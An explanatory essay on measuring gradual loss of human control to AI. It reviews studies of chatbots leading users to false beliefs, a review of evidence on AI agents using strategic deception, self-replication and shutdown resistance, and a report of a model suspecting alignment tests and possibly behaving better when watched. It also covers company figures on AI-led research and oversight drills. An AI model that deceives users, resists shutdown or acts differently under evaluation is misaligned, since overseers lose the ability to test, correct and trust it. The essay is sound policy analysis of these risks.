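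Sharma and colleagues graded over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, with a sharp increase around June 2025. The researchers could not determine the cause. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started to leave ratings. The researchers had to rely on rated conversations because Anthropic keeps ordinary ones only for a limited time. This protects users' privacy, but nobody can now reconstruct a baseline from the ordinary conversations of earlier years.

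Users rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential above average. They also gave above-average ratings when they had adopted false beliefs, but much lower ratings when they had acted against their values. Customers may therefore not drive a misleading chatbot out of the market. Sharma and colleagues caution that the ratings could also reflect a lasting human desire to defer to others.

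The study is only indirectly relevant to gradual disempowerment, because a voter could leave every conversation with accurate beliefs while her government came to depend on her less. Sharma and colleagues suggest a connection between the two. Teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone, and if the AI distorts those teams' judgement, more and more important work could stop reflecting human values. They did not measure this. They also graded each conversation separately, so they could not detect the slow drift over many sessions that Li and colleagues describe.

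### Evidence on AI agents that resist control

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed research on a different danger, that of an AI agent actively resisting human oversight. They assessed 19 studies of eight properties that could make this possible, such as strategic deception, self-replication and resistance to shutdown. Three researchers independently graded whether each study measured the property it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its findings would hold outside the laboratory.

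The review concluded that loss of control is "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability. Strategic deception had the broadest support, but mostly from artificial settings. The two studies of self-copying had conflicting results. No study received the top grade for whether its results would hold in real use.

That gap may be permanent for the most dangerous abilities. Ecologists can add nitrogen to a test plot to see whether the heather dies, but no responsible laboratory would let an AI system escape to find out whether it could keep running on its own.

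The review covers systems available up to mid-2025, and some of its findings are already out of date. It found that the evidence was slightly against models having situational awareness, which is knowledge of themselves and their circumstances. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) describes a test in which an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that researchers might be testing its alignment. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in use, which makes other tests less reliable too.

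Uuk and colleagues excluded passive loss of control, in which people delegate decisions out of trust or competitive pressure until they can no longer oversee them. This is the kind that mainly worries Kulveit and colleagues. A regulator could therefore have excellent evidence that no AI agent would resist its developers and still know nothing about this slower loss of control.

### How much research AI companies delegate

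Kulveit and colleagues also recommend measures for narrower fields such as research. AI companies are a useful early case because they use their own models heavily, and three released figures in autumn 2026.

Anthropic's figure comes from *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Campbell (2026) reported it in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. OpenAI's figure comes from *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), and Google DeepMind's comes from Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026).

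| Company | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of AI research and development that Claude led under human supervision, based on ratings by the company's own models | 26% in August, up from under 1% in February |
| OpenAI | Share of research tasks that agents completed unaided, among those handed to them that would take a person two to four hours | 46% in October, up from 23% in March |
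| Google DeepMind | Share of code changes that still needed a person to steer or contribute | About 88% |

Nobody can rank the companies by these numbers, because Anthropic's percentage is a share of all its research and development, whereas OpenAI's covers only tasks that researchers had already chosen to give to an agent. If agents completed 23% of 40 such tasks in March and 46% of only 20 well-chosen tasks in October, their success rate would have doubled without any increase in the work AI did, since they would have completed about nine tasks each time.

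The amount of code AI writes is an even weaker guide to who makes the decisions. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026) takes its figure from a securities filing, but Claude had led only 26% of research and development the month before. At Google DeepMind, AI wrote most of the production code, but people still took part in most changes.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). According to a summary by Globaia, METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3, and it attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Most of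 that 80% came from AI helping researchers, because AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself.

Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant acceleration. At the end of November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). Both statements could be true, since October's figures covered an earlier period, but outsiders can't check this without a common measure.

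Scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed pretraining loss, a measure that could serve as a common limit. It describes how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training, so it falls as models improve. Researchers often express it as perplexity. A perplexity of 8 means the model's average uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among eight equally likely continuations.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. In November he proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a certain milestone. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded by publishing Anthropic's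 loss figures and describing the measure's advantages and drawbacks.

Like the Dutch nitrogen rule, this proposal requires the safeguard to exist before the new risk does, which is the rule's best feature. However, loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore make its models far more capable without crossing a limit on loss, and the change would go unnoticed unless the other measurements detected it. Loss, like compute, also does not measure whether a ministry still has enough caseworkers.

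### Delegation is not the same as lost control

People can delegate almost all of the work to AI and still keep control, just as someone who hires a builder keeps control of the house as long as they can inspect the work, change the plans or dismiss the builder. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 coding sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction for people with greater expertise, so those who delegated most were often the best able to judge the result.

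According to Benzinga's *Anthropic's Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026), three independent research groups studied roughly 250,000 conversations and found that people delegated consequential tasks in more than half of them. This doesn't establish that those people lost control, but losing control of consequential tasks would do more harm than losing control of minor ones.

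People can lose a skill without losing control. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation. In their view, losing a skill is disempowering only if people needed it to see the world accurately, judge it by their own values or act on those values. For an institution, a practical test is whether its staff could take a decision back from the software. This test resembles Justice Burke's question about whether a right was still meaningful.

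The benefits ministry could measure this directly by picking five of its 50 offices at random once a year and switching off their software for a day. Each office handles about 20,000 claims a year, or 80 per working day. If an office's staff decided only 40 claims that day, the office would have kept half its original capacity.

The ministry could also test whether caseworkers check the software's drafts. It might plant 100 drafts, each containing a known error, among a month's claims, count how many the caseworkers caught, and correct the rest before they reached a claimant. If caseworkers caught 90 in the first year and 55 in the third, human review would have weakened, even if nobody had left and someone had still signed every decision.

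Parliament could use such results to set a minimum number of claims that caseworkers must be able to decide per day, instead of a minimum number of caseworkers. This would be closer to what it wants to protect, because 1,400 caseworkers who have forgotten how to decide a claim are little use in an emergency. The tests would cause some delays, and staff who knew the date of a drill could prepare for it.

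No comparable drill exists for a whole economy or culture. A government could not switch off AI in every bank for a day without causing the kind of damage it wanted to prevent. Researchers could compare countries that automate at different speeds, but those countries would differ in many other ways. Kulveit and colleagues leave open the point at which human influence becomes critically weak, and none of the evidence so far shows where that point is.

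### Who should do the measuring

Most of the data come from the companies whose products researchers want to assess. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot measure how much AI speeds up its own development, so the evidence has to come from inside companies. Anthropic has proposed that companies publish how much of their research AI performs, how they allocate their compute and how well people oversee AI agents. It also plans to let outside evaluators from several organisations verify such figures.

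METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows both the value and the limits of this approach. According to the assessment, METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had removed information. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster.

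The Aarhus Convention, an environmental treaty, requires authorities to release information on emissions that is relevant to protecting the environment, even if a company considers it commercially confidential. An equally strict rule for AI research could backfire, because publishing how one company accelerated its work might help others accelerate theirs. A public inspector could instead see all the evidence and publish only the totals. The case for secrecy is much weaker for figures on staffing or human oversight.

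Environmental agencies can also check what polluters report against independent measurements. Under the American sulphur programme, instruments measured emissions from the chimneys while scientists separately monitored the rain and lakes. If a power company had under-reported its emissions, scientists might have detected the discrepancy in the lakes. Nobody independently monitors human control in this way, although Smuha has proposed an agency that would.

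Some experts doubt that outsiders can verify claims about AI at all. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that arms control relies on physical measurements that experts can check for themselves. One treaty banned a Soviet missile that looked the same from the outside as a permitted one, so inspectors told them apart by the neutrons their warheads emitted. Researchers have no equally conclusive way to examine an AI model for dangerous behaviour.

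This is a serious problem for treaties on military AI, but a smaller one for measuring dependence, because a statistics office doesn't need to look inside the model. It can ask a bank how many employees could still assess a loan without software, and then test some of them.

A public agency could also keep its methods stable. In January, Anthropic (2026) introduced new measures of how people use Claude, including how much autonomy they give it. By June, Anthropic (2026) had found that chat transcripts no longer fully captured how people used AI, and it changed how it collected data. The change was reasonable, but such changes can make it hard to tell whether people's behaviour or the method has shifted. An agency could run the old and new methods side by side for a year to connect the two series.

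But monitoring AI use is more intrusive than monitoring a chimney. A government that read citizens' chatbot conversations to protect their independence would threaten that independence. Sharma and colleagues reduced this problem by having software summarise groups of conversations, so researchers did not need to read individual ones. For an agency, surveys and drills in workplaces would be safer and would measure dependence more directly.

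### People disagree about how much to delegate

In the hypothetical lake example, the farmers want good harvests and would be just as happy to have them without the phosphorus pollution. With AI, delegation is often the benefit itself, so limiting it can take away part of what people want from it. A caseworker who has to redo every AI draft saves no time, and a driverless car that needs a driver loses most of its value.

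Leading figures in the industry argued about this publicly in November 2026. That month, Axios's *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, both spoke in favour of keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

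Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (November 2026), Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

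Amodei's distinction is clear for a single car journey but less clear when delegation accumulates. Deciding one benefits claim is a task. But if the law requires only that claimants be "unable to work", software that applies those words to a million claims a year largely determines what they mean, even though nobody decided to let it govern.

A simple count of delegated decisions would also treat some gains in influence as losses. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest developing AI delegates that faithfully represent people's interests. If a claimant has an AI delegate argue her appeal and it wins, she has gained influence over the result, but the count would record a loss. Other claimants might prefer software to a prejudiced caseworker.

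A more useful measure is whether people can still reverse a decision to delegate. A country could then automate as much as its voters wanted, as long as it kept the means to change course. People who disagree about how much to delegate could all support keeping delegation reversible, for the same reason that people with different politics support regular elections. But the ministry would have to pay for skills it seldom used, and this approach would not satisfy anyone who wants to hand over some decisions permanently.

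### When the harm weakens the regulator

Losing human control also puts at risk the institutions that are supposed to protect it. Environmental agencies have always faced pressure from the industries they regulate, but a polluted lake does not make voters, judges or officials any less able to order a clean-up.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections between the economy, culture and the state can spread harm as easily as they can limit it, so we cannot rely on the three to correct one another. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its profits to influence both laws and public attitudes. This example only partly supports their argument, because many governments eventually restricted smoking. However, those governments still depended on their citizens for taxes and labour.

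Using one institution to repair another can also create a new weakness. A state that protects its citizens from manipulative AI content has to decide what content is acceptable, which gives it more power over how they see the world. Giving voters more direct control over the state could limit that power, but it would leave the state more exposed to AI's influence on public opinion.

A simple model with invented numbers shows how this could produce a point of no return. Suppose competition adds 5 percentage points a year to the share of public decisions that people can no longer reverse. A government at full strength could win back 8 points a year, but its strength declines in proportion to the share already lost. When 30% is lost, it wins back 5.6 points a year and the share shrinks, but when 45% is lost, it wins back only 4.4 and the share keeps growing. The tipping point is 37.5%, where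 the government wins back exactly the 5 points that competition adds.

If the government's strength did not depend on the share of decisions already lost, the government would always win back more than it lost. The threshold in this model exists because the government weakens as it loses decisions, even though every lost decision counts the same. Nobody knows the real rates, or whether a government's strength would decline so steadily. Still, the model suggests that a regulator's capacity to act is worth measuring alongside the harm.

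Measurement could become less reliable in a similar way, whereas a sulphur monitor does not become less accurate as the air gets dirtier. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much research Claude led, and Sharma and colleagues used Claude to grade conversations with Claude. Using AI was sensible because people could not have read 1.5 million conversations, and the researchers compared a sample of the grades with human ones. That comparison will mean less if fewer people can grade well without AI.

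An agency that measured human control would therefore need enough staff to grade a sample by hand, and should be among the last to cut those posts. Parliament could also decide on the response in advance, for example by passing a law that automatically banned further staff cuts at any benefits office whose caseworkers caught fewer than 80 of the 100 planted errors. A weakened agency could apply such a rule more easily than win a new political argument, though a later parliament could repeal it.
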